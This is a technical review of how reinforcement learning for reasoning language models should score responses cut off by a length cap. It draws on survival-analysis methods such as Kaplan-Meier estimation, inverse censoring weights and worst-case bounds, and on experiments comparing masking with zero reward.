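In the table of eight responses, suppose that those ending at 100 and 250 tokens are right and those ending at 200 and 400 are wrong. Each ending lowers the survival estimate, and we can add up the drops separately for right and wrong responses. The drops total 0.271 for right responses and 0.438 for wrong ones, which leaves an estimated 0.292 of responses still running at 500 tokens.

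Running Kaplan-Meier on the right endings alone, and treating wrong endings as if a cap had stopped them, gives 0.30 instead of 0.271. The error comes from assuming that a response that ended wrong might still have ended right later.

The share of responses that finish correctly by the cap is the product pr, which is also the mean score when cut-off responses get zero reward. Jiang and colleagues fit a single statistical model to responses from ten model configurations on competition mathematics problems, and use it to estimate this share for every budget up to the cap. They use the estimates to decide which model to call and how many tokens to allow. With hypothetical token prices, this cut the mean cost by 53% relative to a strong reference, with 96.4% correct completions compared with 97.3% for the reference.

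Trainers could use the same idea without fitting anything. From a batch generated under a cap of 8,000 tokens, they can calculate what p and r would have been for the same model under 4,000 or 2,000, because any response longer than the lower cap would have been cut off. The batch provides no information about p and r under a cap of 16,000. Jiang and colleagues likewise limit their predictions to budgets within the observed range.

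### Nothing beyond a single cap

Kaplan-Meier could improve on simple counting in Nagpal's test because the caps varied. Most training runs give every response the same cap, so no response is censored before that length. The Kaplan-Meier product then reduces to the fraction of responses still running at each length, the same result as simple counting, and it gives no estimate beyond the cap.

Suppose 40% of responses are still running at a cap of 4,000 tokens. Without the cap, 16% would still be running at 8,000 tokens if responses kept ending at the same average rate, but 40% would be if all the remaining ones were stuck in loops. Both are consistent with what we observed, so we can't choose between them from the capped data alone.

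Many survival models rule out loops from the start. Zilberstein and colleagues, for example, assume that everyone under study eventually has the event in question. For language models it makes more sense to include a never-finishing fraction c:

$$S(k) = c + (1-c)\,S_0(k)$$

where S₀ is the survival function of the responses that do end. Medical statisticians use models of this form, called cure models, for patients who will never relapse. To estimate c, they need follow-up long enough for the curve to level off. A cap in the middle of the curve doesn't provide that, because a larger c with a short tail gives the same data as a smaller c with a long one.

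The fraction of responses that would never finish also matters for the reward. A response that never ends can't be right, so its missing reward is known to be zero. If half of the cut-off responses are endless loops and the rest would have been right 60% of the time, u is 0.3.

Even full knowledge of the lengths would not determine u, because correctness can change with length, which makes the censoring informative. Part of this relationship comes from differences between prompts. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a small model on generated counting problems under a cap of 4,352 tokens. After GRPO training on two of the three problem sets, the cap cut off 13% of responses to the hardest third of the test problems, compared with about 8% across the whole test.

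For example, suppose 95% of responses to an easy prompt finish and 90% of those are right, while only 40% of responses to a hard prompt finish and 30% of those are right. Pooling all finished responses gives an accuracy of 72%, because most of them come from the easy prompt. If the trainer instead assumes that each prompt's cut-off responses would have been right as often as its finished ones, the estimate is 60%.

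GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, which solves this part of the problem, but it doesn't correct for differences among responses to the same prompt. The long attempts may have gone wrong early, in which case u is lower than r, or they may be the careful ones, in which case u may be higher than r.

### Weighting the long responses that finish

Inverse probability of censoring weighting is meant to compensate for cut-off responses by giving more weight to finished ones. If a response of a certain length had a one-in-four chance of finishing, each one that did finish counts four times, for itself and for three others that the cap cut off.

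Kaplan-Meier does this implicitly. In the example of eight responses above, the estimated fraction of responses with room for 400 tokens is only 3/7. The response that ended at 400 tokens therefore counts for 7/3 of an equal share of 1/8, or 0.292 of the total.

The method's overlap condition requires every kind of case to have some chance of being fully observed. With a single cap of 4,000 tokens, a response that needs 3,000 is certain to finish and gets a weight of 1. A response that needs 5,000 has no chance of finishing, so its weight would be one divided by zero, and there are no finished responses of that length to apply a weight to.

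The finish probability p cannot be used instead, because it describes the prompt, while the method needs the probability that a response of a given length finishes. He and colleagues define finished accuracy as an average over finished responses divided by p, so 1/p looks like a censoring weight. If 60% of responses finish and 60% of those are right, weighting each finished response by 1/0.6 gives an estimated uncapped accuracy of 0.36/0.6, or 60%. This equals r, so the weighting again assumes that u equals r. The resulting gradient is ∇r, which points in the same direction as the gradient from masking with the cut-offs removed from the baseline.

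Random caps meet the condition. Suppose a model writes 400 responses to a prompt. Of these, 240 would end within 4,000 tokens, 144 of them correct, and the other 160 would end between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, 40 of them correct. Accuracy without the lower cap is 184/400, or 46%. Before each response starts, the software randomly sets its cap to 16,000 tokens with a one-in-four chance and to 4,000 otherwise. On average, 40 of the long responses then finish, 10 of them correct. Each long response that finishes counts four times because it had a one-in-four chance of getting the higher cap, so the estimate is (144 + 4 × 10)/400, again 46%.

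Stopping every response at 4,000 tokens, then continuing a random quarter of those cut off, gives the same weights. Either way, this uses at most 480,000 extra tokens, compared with 1.92 million for running all the long responses up to 16,000. The quarter must be random because, if the software continued only responses that looked promising, the weights would have to reflect that choice, and the overlap problem would return for any response with no chance of being continued.

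In training, the weighted score replaces the reward. For a response that would have length L,

$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R\,/\,\Pr(\text{cap} \ge L) & \text{if it finishes} \\ 0 & \text{if it is cut off}\end{cases}$$

This equals the true reward R when averaged over the random cap. The cut-off responses still score zero and stay in the update, but the zero is no longer a guess about how they would have ended, because the long responses that finish compensate for it. Responses that would run past 16,000 tokens still get zero, which is the correct score if users will have 16,000 tokens.

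Small groups make the estimate noisy. If three of eight responses to a prompt are long and each has a one-in-four chance of the higher cap, there is a 42% chance that none gets it. The group's rewards are then the same as they would be under zero reward. In another group, one long correct response may score 4 while the other responses score 0 or 1.

Standard GRPO adds another difficulty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the only correct response in a group is a long one that finished, so that it scores 4 and the others score 0. Because there are only two distinct scores, the division cancels the weight, and it does so in the groups where the long response matters most. A trainer who wanted to use the weight would have to leave the division out.

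No published language-model training appears to use such weights to make up for missing final rewards. The closest method, from *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is for distillation, in which a smaller student model writes responses and a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token. The software draws a random stopping point before each response starts and weights each token's feedback by one over the chance of reaching that token.

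If the stopping points were spread evenly over a maximum of L tokens, the last token would have a 1/L chance of being reached and a weight of L, which could be in the tens of thousands. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the student run to the end of a block of K tokens, which lowers the largest weight to L/K. Compared with training on complete responses, their students of up to 30 billion parameters generated 25–48% fewer tokens and trained 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, with about the same accuracy.

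The proof requires that a token's feedback depend only on the text up to that token, so that cutting off the rest does not change it. A reward for the final answer breaks this condition, because stopping early removes the reward for every token in the response. Trainers could still weight whole responses, as above, but they would save less because an unfinished response contributes only a zero.

Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, also combine random cutoffs with inverse weights, but in reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. They generate and score every response as usual, then pick a random point and compute the update only up to there. This saves memory and computation in the update, but it isn't meant to recover a reward that the length cap has hidden.

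*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many responses to a prompt a model will write before one of them is unsafe. The sampling budget censors this count, and the researchers design the censoring by choosing how to divide the budget among prompts. Someone setting length caps could likewise give more of the high caps to prompts on which many responses get cut off.

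*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) points out that GRPO gets no signal about correctness when every response to a prompt hits the length cap before giving an answer. Its method puts several problems into one response, so the answers completed before the cut-off still count.

### What works in medicine and marketing

Reinforcement learning from censored outcomes has a longer history outside language models. In *Q-Learning with Censored Data*, Goldberg and Kosorok (2012) look for the best sequence of treatments when some patients leave the study early. Their example is advanced lung cancer, where patients receive one to three lines of treatment.

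Q-learning estimates the total reward to expect after each possible treatment, working backwards from the last stage. Dropouts make this difficult because nobody knows how many stages they would have gone through. Goldberg and Kosorok convert the problem into one with a fixed number of stages and weight the data to account for censoring. They prove that the expected survival under the learned rules approaches that of the best possible rules, if the functions they fit can represent the best rules. In a simulated trial, the method found individual treatment plans that did better than any fixed sequence.

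The proof assumes that dropping out is unrelated to the patient's characteristics and survival. It also assumes that the chance of still being under observation at some chosen time horizon stays above a fixed positive number. The method maximises survival only up to that horizon.

A fixed length cap meets the independence requirement, because a constant is independent of every variable. It fails the observation requirement when the horizon lies beyond the cap, because no response is observed past that point. Doctors have to estimate a patient's chance of dropping out from the data, but language-model trainers who draw the caps at random themselves know the censoring probabilities exactly.

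The estimators in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) use records of past decisions to evaluate a new decision rule, such as one for choosing which customers get which offer. If an analyst treats the last observed time as the time of the event, the estimated survival probability is the true probability multiplied by the chance of still being under observation. If the true probability is 0.8 and the chance of still being under observation is 50%, the estimate is 0.4.

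Dividing by the chance of observation removes this bias but adds noise. In the variance formula that Kubota and colleagues derive, a single case contributes S/G − S², where S is the survival probability and G is the chance of observation. For S = 0.5, this contribution rises sevenfold, from 0.25 with full observation (G = 1) to 1.75 when G = 0.25.

A second estimator adds a prediction of the outcome, which reduces the noise. It stays unbiased if either this prediction or the model of past decisions is correct, but the censoring probabilities must be correct in both cases.

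In a test on Starbucks customer records, with artificial censoring that depended on customers' characteristics, the weights cut the mean squared error from 217 to 12 for the simple estimator and from 190 to 11 for the one with predictions. The decisions, which aimed to shorten the time to the first purchase, improved much less. The best corrected learner reached an average of 38.2, against 39.1 for the same method without the correction. So a large bias in evaluation doesn't always lead to much worse choices, probably because it often affects all the options in a similar way. With length caps, the bias affects the options unequally, because only the long responses lose their rewards.

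In both studies the censored quantity is the reward, so if a patient leaves after three years, a method can count those three years as reward already earned. A response cut off after 3,000 tokens, however, may have earned no reward.

The medical methods also assume that the learner does not cause the censoring. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) studies a case where it does. A company decides how much computing capacity to set aside for AI services, and if demand exceeds capacity, it learns only that demand was higher. Suppose demand is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the company keeps resetting its capacity to the average of the demands it observed in full at the previous capacity. If capacity starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.25, then to 0.125, and keeps halving.

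Something similar can happen in training when the model learns only from responses that finished. Chaudhry tested, among other methods, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own responses that a checker has marked correct. All of these ended within the cap. The share of cut-off responses on the test fell from 4.3% to between 2.0% and 3.1%, depending on the training problems. Having fewer long responses also makes it harder to find out whether they would have been right. Masking in GRPO can instead make responses longer, because GRPO also penalises finished wrong answers.

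Retailers face the same difficulty with stock. A shop that sells out knows its sales but not how many more customers would have bought. Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control*, point out that a shop that orders cautiously may never see high demand, so good predictions on past data don't guarantee good decisions. The shop can learn more by sometimes ordering more than it expects to sell. A trainer can likewise learn more by occasionally raising the cap, though this takes extra compute.

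### Restricted questions and assumed tails

If nobody has drawn random caps, one option is to ask only about what lies within the cap. Survival analysts often report the restricted mean, which is the average time up to a fixed horizon, with anything longer counted as the horizon itself. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that point:

$$E[\min(L,T)] = S(0)+S(1)+\dots+S(T-1)$$

For the eight responses above and a horizon of 500 tokens, the restricted mean is about 341 tokens. The plain average of the recorded lengths is 275, and the average for finished responses alone is 238. If some fraction of responses would never finish, the ordinary mean is infinite, but the restricted mean is still well defined.

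The restricted version of accuracy is pr, which is the right goal only when the cap is a condition of use.

Another option is to assume a distribution for the values beyond the cut-off. Tobit models, which economists use for censored measurements, assume a normal distribution and estimate its mean and standard deviation from the exact and censored values together. If response lengths were normally distributed with a mean of 3,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000, responses longer than a cap of 4,000 would average about 4,525. Chen and colleagues use the same formula to estimate how far demand exceeded capacity, and increase the estimate when shortages come one after another. In tests on records from Alibaba's AI services, their method reduced service failures by up to half compared with other methods.

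Zilberstein and colleagues use a related device in a proof. They replace each censored value with the average of all values beyond the cutoff and show that the overall mean stays the same. For rewards, that average is u. A trainer could therefore get the correct mean by scoring every cut-off response as u, but only if they already knew u, so the device helps little on its own.

The observed part of the length curve gives at least some information about the tail. But a Tobit model of rewards would need a further assumption about how accuracy changes beyond the cap, and data from below the cap cannot test it. In the earlier example with random caps, 60% of the short responses were right and only 25% of the long ones. A trainer who saw only the short ones could fit many different curves to their accuracy, and few would give 25% for the long ones.

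### Worst-case bounds

Another option is to assume nothing about the cut-off responses and accept a range. Uncapped accuracy lies between pr, if every cut-off response would have been wrong, and pr + (1 − p), if every one would have been right. The width of the range, 1 − p, is the share of responses that the cap stopped.

Chaudhry uses such bounds to compare GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Both methods trained the same model with the same checker, and any response that reached the cap scored zero in both training and testing. GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on the test, but its models also wrote longer responses and hit the cap more often, so the comparison could have been misleading.

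Chaudhry finds the lower bound on GRPO's lead by counting every cut-off response from the fine-tuned model as right and every one from the GRPO model as wrong. With training on selected problems that the model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points and the cap stopped 3.1% of the fine-tuned model's responses, so the lead is at least 7.8 points. The opposite assumption gives the upper bound.

| Training problems | Observed lead of GRPO | Lower bound | Upper bound |
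|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | +10.9 | +7.8 | +18.4 |
| Easy | +8.4 | +6.0 | +11.4 |
| Mixed | +9.2 | +7.2 | +17.9 |

GRPO therefore leads by at least 6.0 to 7.8 points, whatever is assumed about the unfinished responses. Chaudhry added the bounds after seeing the results, but this matters less than it would for most analyses because the bounds don't depend on a choice of model or threshold that could have been tuned to produce them.

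Smaller differences are less certain. Fine-tuning on the selected problems scored 2.7 points below fine-tuning on the mixed ones, but the bounds run from −4.7 to +0.4. On a separate set of harder problems, the cap cut off between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' responses, and the bounds on every difference include zero.

Chaudhry also retested some of the models with twice the cap. On the selected problems, GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points, inside the range of 7.8 to 18.4. The original cap had cut off 7.6% of the GRPO models' responses, so a gain of about 4 points suggests that roughly half of these would have been right. This estimate is rough because repeating a test on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

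Bounds are much less useful for choosing a scoring rule. When the cap only saves compute, the correct weight on ∇p is r − u. If u can be anything from 0 to 1, the weight can be anything from r − 1 to r. Unless r is exactly 0 or 1, that range includes both positive and negative values, so the bounds don't determine whether training should push the model to finish more or less often.

If we assume that cut-off responses would have been right no more often than finished ones, we know the direction but not the weight, which could be anywhere from the weight under masking with the cut-offs removed to the weight under zero reward. To choose a weight in this range, a trainer has to let some of the cut-off responses continue and see how they end.

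## Measuring what unfinished and early answers are worth

The easiest way to learn about u is to look at how cut-off responses end. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) studied routing, the choice of which model should answer which question. Three models each answered the 500 competition-style problems in the MATH-500 test 30 times, for a total of 45,000 responses, under a generous cap of 65,536 tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, which reason at length before they answer, both got 96.1% right. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not, got 76.2%.

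Only 31 responses reached the cap. In 25 of them, the last 4,096 tokens consisted of a shorter passage repeated exactly, and in four of those the passage was a single token. The other six also used very few distinct tokens near the end.

Zero is a good guess for the reward of a response in such a loop, but it is not certain, because five of the Llama model's long responses also repeated themselves and then stopped normally. The results also leave out the model that might have produced the most cut-off responses. Chen had planned to include Llama 3.1 8B as a fourth model, and it hit the cap in two of eight trial requests. Chen abandoned the run after three hours, when the model had finished less than a third of its responses.

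### Re-scoring under lower caps

A run with a generous cap also shows how many correct answers a tighter cap would have lost. Chen re-scored the same responses as if the software had stopped them earlier. A cap of 32,768 tokens would have lost two correct answers from Nano, five from Super and none from Llama. A cap of 8,192 would have lost nearly 5% of Nano's correct answers and over 7% of Super's.

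These losses and the lengths of the wrong answers put bounds on u. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Nano would have lost between 670 and 700 correct responses. Another 580 responses scored zero, and their median length was 9,924 tokens, so the cap would have stopped at least 290 of them and possibly all. The would-be accuracy u is therefore between 54% and 71%. The same reasoning gives the other bounds in the table, which count the few responses that reached 65,536 tokens as wrong.

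| Cap in tokens | Would-be accuracy, Nano | Would-be accuracy, Super |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 54–71% | 64–79% |
| 16,384 | 20–51% | 37% or more |
| 32,768 | 18% or less | 24% or less |

Nano's finished accuracy under the 8,192 cap would be about 98% or higher. The ideal weight on ∇p, r − u, would then be between 0.27 and 0.46. Zero reward gives a weight of about 0.98, and both forms of masking give a weight below 0.1, so none of the standard rules is close to the ideal.

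But that calculation pools easy and hard problems, which makes long responses look worse than they would within a single GRPO group. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how much of the difference comes from the pooling. Every 512 tokens, they branched off from a response in progress and asked the model for an immediate answer, while the original response continued undisturbed.

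For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracy of these on-the-spot answers among unfinished responses fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The responses still running had improved their answers, which added 8.5 points, but other responses, most of them correct, had finished and left the group, which subtracted 16.8. Zhou and colleagues found the same two opposing effects in all six models they tested. The gap between r and u within a single problem may therefore be much smaller than in the pooled figures.

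*The Shape of Overthinking (2026)* offers weaker evidence from AIME competition problems. Accuracy on the 2024 problems was 73.2% with no length limit and 80.6% after dropping the 29.9% of responses that ran past 12,000 words. Treating both figures as simple shares of responses implies that 56% of the dropped responses were correct. This is a rough indication at best, because the reported accuracies must be some other kind of average. If they were simple shares, the same calculation would give more correct responses between 8,000 and 10,000 words than there were responses of that length.

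### Giving cut-off responses more room

Another design raises the cap and counts how many responses now finish. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B attempt 100 hard programming problems five times each, with up to 250,000 tokens per attempt. They then cut the same outputs to 128,000 tokens and scored them again. Of the 500 attempts, 150 reached the lower limit and 124 reached the higher one. The pass rate was 66.8% at the lower limit and 70.0% at the higher one, or 16 more passing attempts overall. Because both scores come from the same outputs, random variation between runs cannot explain the difference.

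The grader gives credit for a working program anywhere in the text, even in the middle of unfinished reasoning. Only 35 attempts contained no program at 128,000 tokens, so at least 115 of the 150 cut-off attempts did contain one. The 16 attempts measure what the extra tokens added, so we can't conclude from them that u is 16 out of 150. According to Gao and colleagues, the model had often found a solution and then kept rechecking it until the cap. In eight attempts it became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing a program, once repeating the same phrase 7,743 times.

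When the cap is tighter, many more of the cut-off responses finish if given more room. When Zhou and colleagues raised the cap for their smallest model from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of responses cut off fell from 44% to 11%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which examines how reliably researchers can label training problems as hard, reports a similar effect from a similar change.

| Study | Lower cap | Cut off | Higher cap | Cut off |
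|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* | 1,024 | 9.6% | 5,120 | 3.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4,096 | 44% | 16,384 | 11% |
| Gao and colleagues | 128,000 | 30% | 250,000 | 25% |

The last row only doubles the cap, while the others multiply it by four or five. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models (2026)* also found little change in a small model's cut-off rate when the cap doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Whether a cap is generous depends on the task as well as the number of tokens. A cap of 65,536 tokens cuts off almost no attempts on MATH-500, while a cap twice that size still cuts off three in ten on hard programming problems.

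A response that was cut off might still have been wrong if it had finished. *Committed Before Reasoning (2026)* gave a model questions about getting to a car wash, where the sensible answer depends on the car being there too. A cap of 1,024 tokens stopped 31 responses before they reached an answer that could be marked wrong, which made reasoning seem to help the model avoid the wrong answer. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, all 210 responses finished and the apparent benefit disappeared. The second run generated new responses instead of continuing the old ones, but it suggests that most of the 31 would have ended wrong.

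A tight cap does not necessarily distort everything a trainer measures. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, the sets of hard problems under the two caps overlapped by 90% (problems in both sets divided by problems in either), close to the 88% overlap between two runs under the same cap.

### Sampling several endings from one point

Continuing a cut-off response once shows one way it could have ended. Sampling several continuations from the same point gives an estimate of the probability that it ends correctly. In the NVIDIA study *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) did this with responses to the mathematics problems in the DAPO dataset. For each of two models with about 30 billion parameters, they kept the first 90% of each reasoning trace and had the model write new endings.

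For short correct responses to hard problems, only about 74% of the new endings were correct. Almost all of them should have been correct if the reasoning had already determined the answer. New endings for longer correct responses were correct more often. A substantial fraction of wrong responses also led to correct new endings, more often when the original was short.

Qian and colleagues conclude that many short correct answers are lucky guesses, and that ordinary training reinforces the inconclusive reasoning behind them. That is plausible, but the 74% may have another explanation. A model may take an important step in the last tenth of its reasoning, such as catching an error, that other continuations from the same point miss. The original answer would then come from reasoning rather than a guess, even though the model could not reliably repeat it.

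Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found a similar instability when they cut responses earlier, 75% of the way through. They tested five models, four of which were not in the NVIDIA study. Depending on the model and the test, a new ending repeated a correct answer 45–96% of the time and a wrong one 14–62% of the time. Correct answers were always more stable than wrong ones, and they were more stable on easier problems. When a new ending changes a wrong answer, the new answer may also be wrong.

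*Re² (2026)* found less value in wrong responses. It kept the first 20% to 80% of an incorrect response and compared the accuracy of new completions with that of starting over. For most incorrect responses, keeping even the first 20% lowered accuracy significantly. Both results can be true, since some wrong responses can be close to a solution even if starting over is better for most.

All these prefixes come from finished responses, so the researchers knew the full lengths and could choose to cut at 75% or 90%. A length cap, however, stops a response at an unknown fraction of its full length. To measure u directly, a trainer has to continue the response from the point where the cap stopped it, with enough room to finish.

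### Answering now or reasoning on

Guessing near the cap helps only if early answers are accurate enough compared with those reached by continuing. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which their smallest model would have answered correctly if stopped, and sampled four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, so a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

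Zhou and colleagues also calculated the most that any stopping rule could gain, by stopping each response at its best moment according to the correct answer, which isn't available when a model is in use. Accuracy rose by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical stopping rules they tried improved accuracy while saving tokens, and those that saved tokens with the smaller model lowered its accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. For small models on mathematics, then, a scoring rule that trains the model to guess early lowers accuracy below what it would have reached with more tokens.

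An immediate answer also doesn't reliably predict how a response would have ended. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted into the reasoning a sentence that claimed an error and proposed a wrong answer. Only 32.2% of answers were correct when the model had to answer immediately afterwards, compared with 93.6% when it could continue, almost the same as without the insertion. So a trainer who scores an answer requested at the cap is measuring the value of guessing, which can be far from u.

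### Training on the average of several endings

Qian and colleagues also turned their measurement into a training method called double-rollout. For each response, the software keeps the first 90% of the reasoning, samples eight new endings, and replaces the original reward with their average reward. A lucky guess then gets a reward below 1, and a wrong answer after promising reasoning gets a reward above 0. If a wrong response ends up with a positive advantage, the software swaps it for one of the correct continuations so that training doesn't reinforce the wrong answer.

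Eight endings, each a tenth as long as the original reasoning, add about 80% to the tokens generated, and the final answers bring the total to roughly double. To prevent a larger increase, the software limits each new ending to a tenth of the length of the original reasoning, plus 1,000 tokens for mathematics or 4,000 for programming. The method therefore also cuts off endings that would exceed this limit.

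The comparison included ordinary GRPO with 16 responses per problem, and a much more expensive version with 128.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before training | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| Nemotron, GRPO | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Nemotron, GRPO with 128 responses | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Nemotron, double-rollout | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
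| Qwen, before training | 92.5% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 93.3% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen, GRPO with 128 responses | 90.4% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Qwen, double-rollout | 93.3% | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The gain doesn't come from more samples alone, since GRPO with 128 responses takes about eight times as much compute per step as ordinary GRPO and does no better overall. On programming problems, double-rollout scored best on one of two tests with each model and below a GRPO baseline on the other.

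The size of the gain is less certain. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest total score on the same tests that appear in the results. This inflates all the scores, especially for runs whose scores fluctuate most. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.9-point lead on AIME 2026 amounts to little more than one problem. The researchers also say that swapping wrong responses helped, so the gain can't all be due to the better reward estimate.

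Double-rollout partly offsets its extra computation by peaking in fewer steps than GRPO in three of the four combinations of model and training data. In those three, double-rollout peaked after between 16 and 30 steps and GRPO after 44 or 45. In the fourth, both peaked after 30.

The researchers also used the Nemotron model to test how much reasoning to keep. Mean accuracy over the three AIME tests was 93.8% with 90% kept, 92.6% with 75% and 93.3% with 50%, compared with 90.8% for GRPO. Keeping a quarter or less made the model worse after training, because the average then mostly reflects how hard the problem is. Keeping 99% gave only 91.4%, since the answer is often already in the text by then.

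Two endings per response were enough for an average of 92.9%. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage (2026)* warns that estimates from too few continuations can have the wrong sign, so that training discourages good reasoning. That danger is probably smaller at 90%, where little remains undecided, than for a cut-off response that is still far from an answer.

Qian and colleagues then added a bonus for short responses, which only reliably correct responses could earn. Even with a large bonus, every checkpoint from these runs averaged at least 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, whereas GRPO with a length penalty went below 15,000 but lost accuracy. This fits their view that the usual way of rewarding short responses reinforces guesses.

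### Predicting how much is left

When a response reaches the cap, it would help to know whether it was about to finish. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. It is too simple to compute the answer on its own, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the model.

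Before the first token of the response, the probe's average error in predicting total length on ordinary text was 57–88% of the error from always guessing the median. During the response, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at the token "Wait", where a model often starts to reconsider its answer, compared with an average drop of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. Adding the probe's weights to one model's activations changed its average response length from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283. The direction defined by these weights can therefore control length, but the model may not use it in normal operation.

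Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and excluded every response that reached the limit, because its remaining length was unknown. For the Llama model, this removed at most 0.5% of responses to grade-school mathematics problems, 14–16% on a harder mathematics set and up to 37.5% on a set of long reasoning problems. The probes were trained only on responses that finished within the limit, and the researchers state that their results do not address whether a model can detect that it will exceed it. In one long response they show, the probe predicted 277 tokens when about 800 remained. Survival methods could use the excluded responses by treating the token limit as a lower bound on their length.

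### Would-be accuracy under generous and tight caps

When a cap is generous for the model and the task, u appears to be low. The best support comes from Chen's results, where u was at most 18% for Nano and 24% for Super at 32,768 tokens, and the responses cut off at 65,536 were mostly loops. When u is this low, zero reward is close to the right score. However, this evidence comes from one test that the reasoning models almost always pass. The programming results don't settle whether u is also low on harder tasks, because the grader gave credit to unfinished work.

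Under tight caps, u can be much higher, depending on the problem. A cap of only a few tokens would stop every response, so u would equal the model's accuracy without a cap, which is 96% for Nano on MATH-500 and very low for the model with the car wash questions. A tight cap therefore hides the most reward on long problems that the model can solve, and giving cut-off responses zero reward on those problems pushes the model too hard towards finishing. None of these studies measured u for each problem during training, so how far it differs from r within a GRPO group is unknown.

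## Controlled comparisons of penalising and masking

Without measurements of u for each problem, researchers compare scoring rules by training the same model under each rule and testing the results. These comparisons include effects that a formula for the average update leaves out, such as noise in small groups and changes in the model over hundreds of steps. But training is expensive, so most published comparisons have only one run per rule, and a poor result may be due to chance rather than the rule.

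### Masking and a gradual penalty in DAPO

Papers about masking usually trace it to *DAPO*, which trained the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. A base model has learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, as the researchers added changes one at a time.

| Change | AIME 2024 |
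|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO with zero reward | 30% |
| + masking | 36% |
| + a looser limit on raising a token's probability | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + discarding prompts with all or no responses correct | 50% |

The researchers tested each change only on top of the earlier ones, and saw a gain of six points when they added masking and three when they added the gradual penalty. Masking and the penalty act on mostly the same responses, so whichever was added first may have been credited with most of the gain. The paper also doesn't report how many responses the cap cut off, which makes its results hard to compare with later experiments.

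DAPO runs on verl, an open-source training library. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to the released code, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, did not use masking because it overlaps with the penalty. Masking must therefore have been removed somewhere below the second row of the table, most likely when the penalty was added. If so, the increase from 38% to 41% is the penalty's gain over masking, not over zero reward.

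The same guide lists reruns of three of the configurations.

| Configuration | Paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the gradual penalty | 41% | 44% |
| With averaging over all tokens | 42% | 50% |
| With discarding of prompts as well | 50% | 52% |

Averaging over all tokens adds one point in the paper and six in the reruns, while discarding prompts adds eight in the paper and two in the reruns. Differences in software versions and some of the hardware between the reruns may partly explain this. The gain attributed to a single change can evidently shift by five or six points when someone repeats the experiment, and the whole gain from masking is six points.

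### Whether cut-offs stay in the baseline

He and colleagues compared zero reward with both forms of masking. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already reasons at length, and sampled 16 responses per problem under a cap of about 8,000 tokens. In their main run, which had the same cap, about 40% of responses were cut off at first.

Based on the gradient weights, with 40% of responses cut off, masking them should push the model to finish its responses 40% as strongly as giving them zero reward, provided they still count towards the baseline. If they are also removed from the baseline, masking should provide no such push. The results of the three runs followed the predicted order.

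| Rule | Share cut off | Finished accuracy | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Fell fastest | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masking, kept in the baseline | Fell more slowly | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masking, removed from the baseline | Rose | Rose | Fell |

Removal improved accuracy among finished responses, as He and colleagues had wanted. But part of the improvement came from the model finishing less often, so it solved fewer training problems within the cap.

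They then tested all three models on AIME 2024 with room for 32,000 tokens, where the cap rarely matters. All three were equally accurate, so the gain in finished accuracy under removal did not carry over. He and colleagues suggest that removal left the model with less to learn from, because more cut-offs mean fewer responses in each update. Their software also skips any prompt on which every advantage is zero, which probably made this worse. If 10 of 16 responses finish and all 10 are right, giving the other 6 zero reward still produces an update, whereas removing them leaves every advantage at zero, so the software skips the prompt.

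He and colleagues left masking out of their final training because the model trained with zero reward for cut-off responses reached the same accuracy with shorter responses, and improved further once they raised the cap. But the equal accuracy at 32,000 tokens is only weak evidence that the rules are equally good, because this stage of training hardly changed accuracy at that length under any rule.

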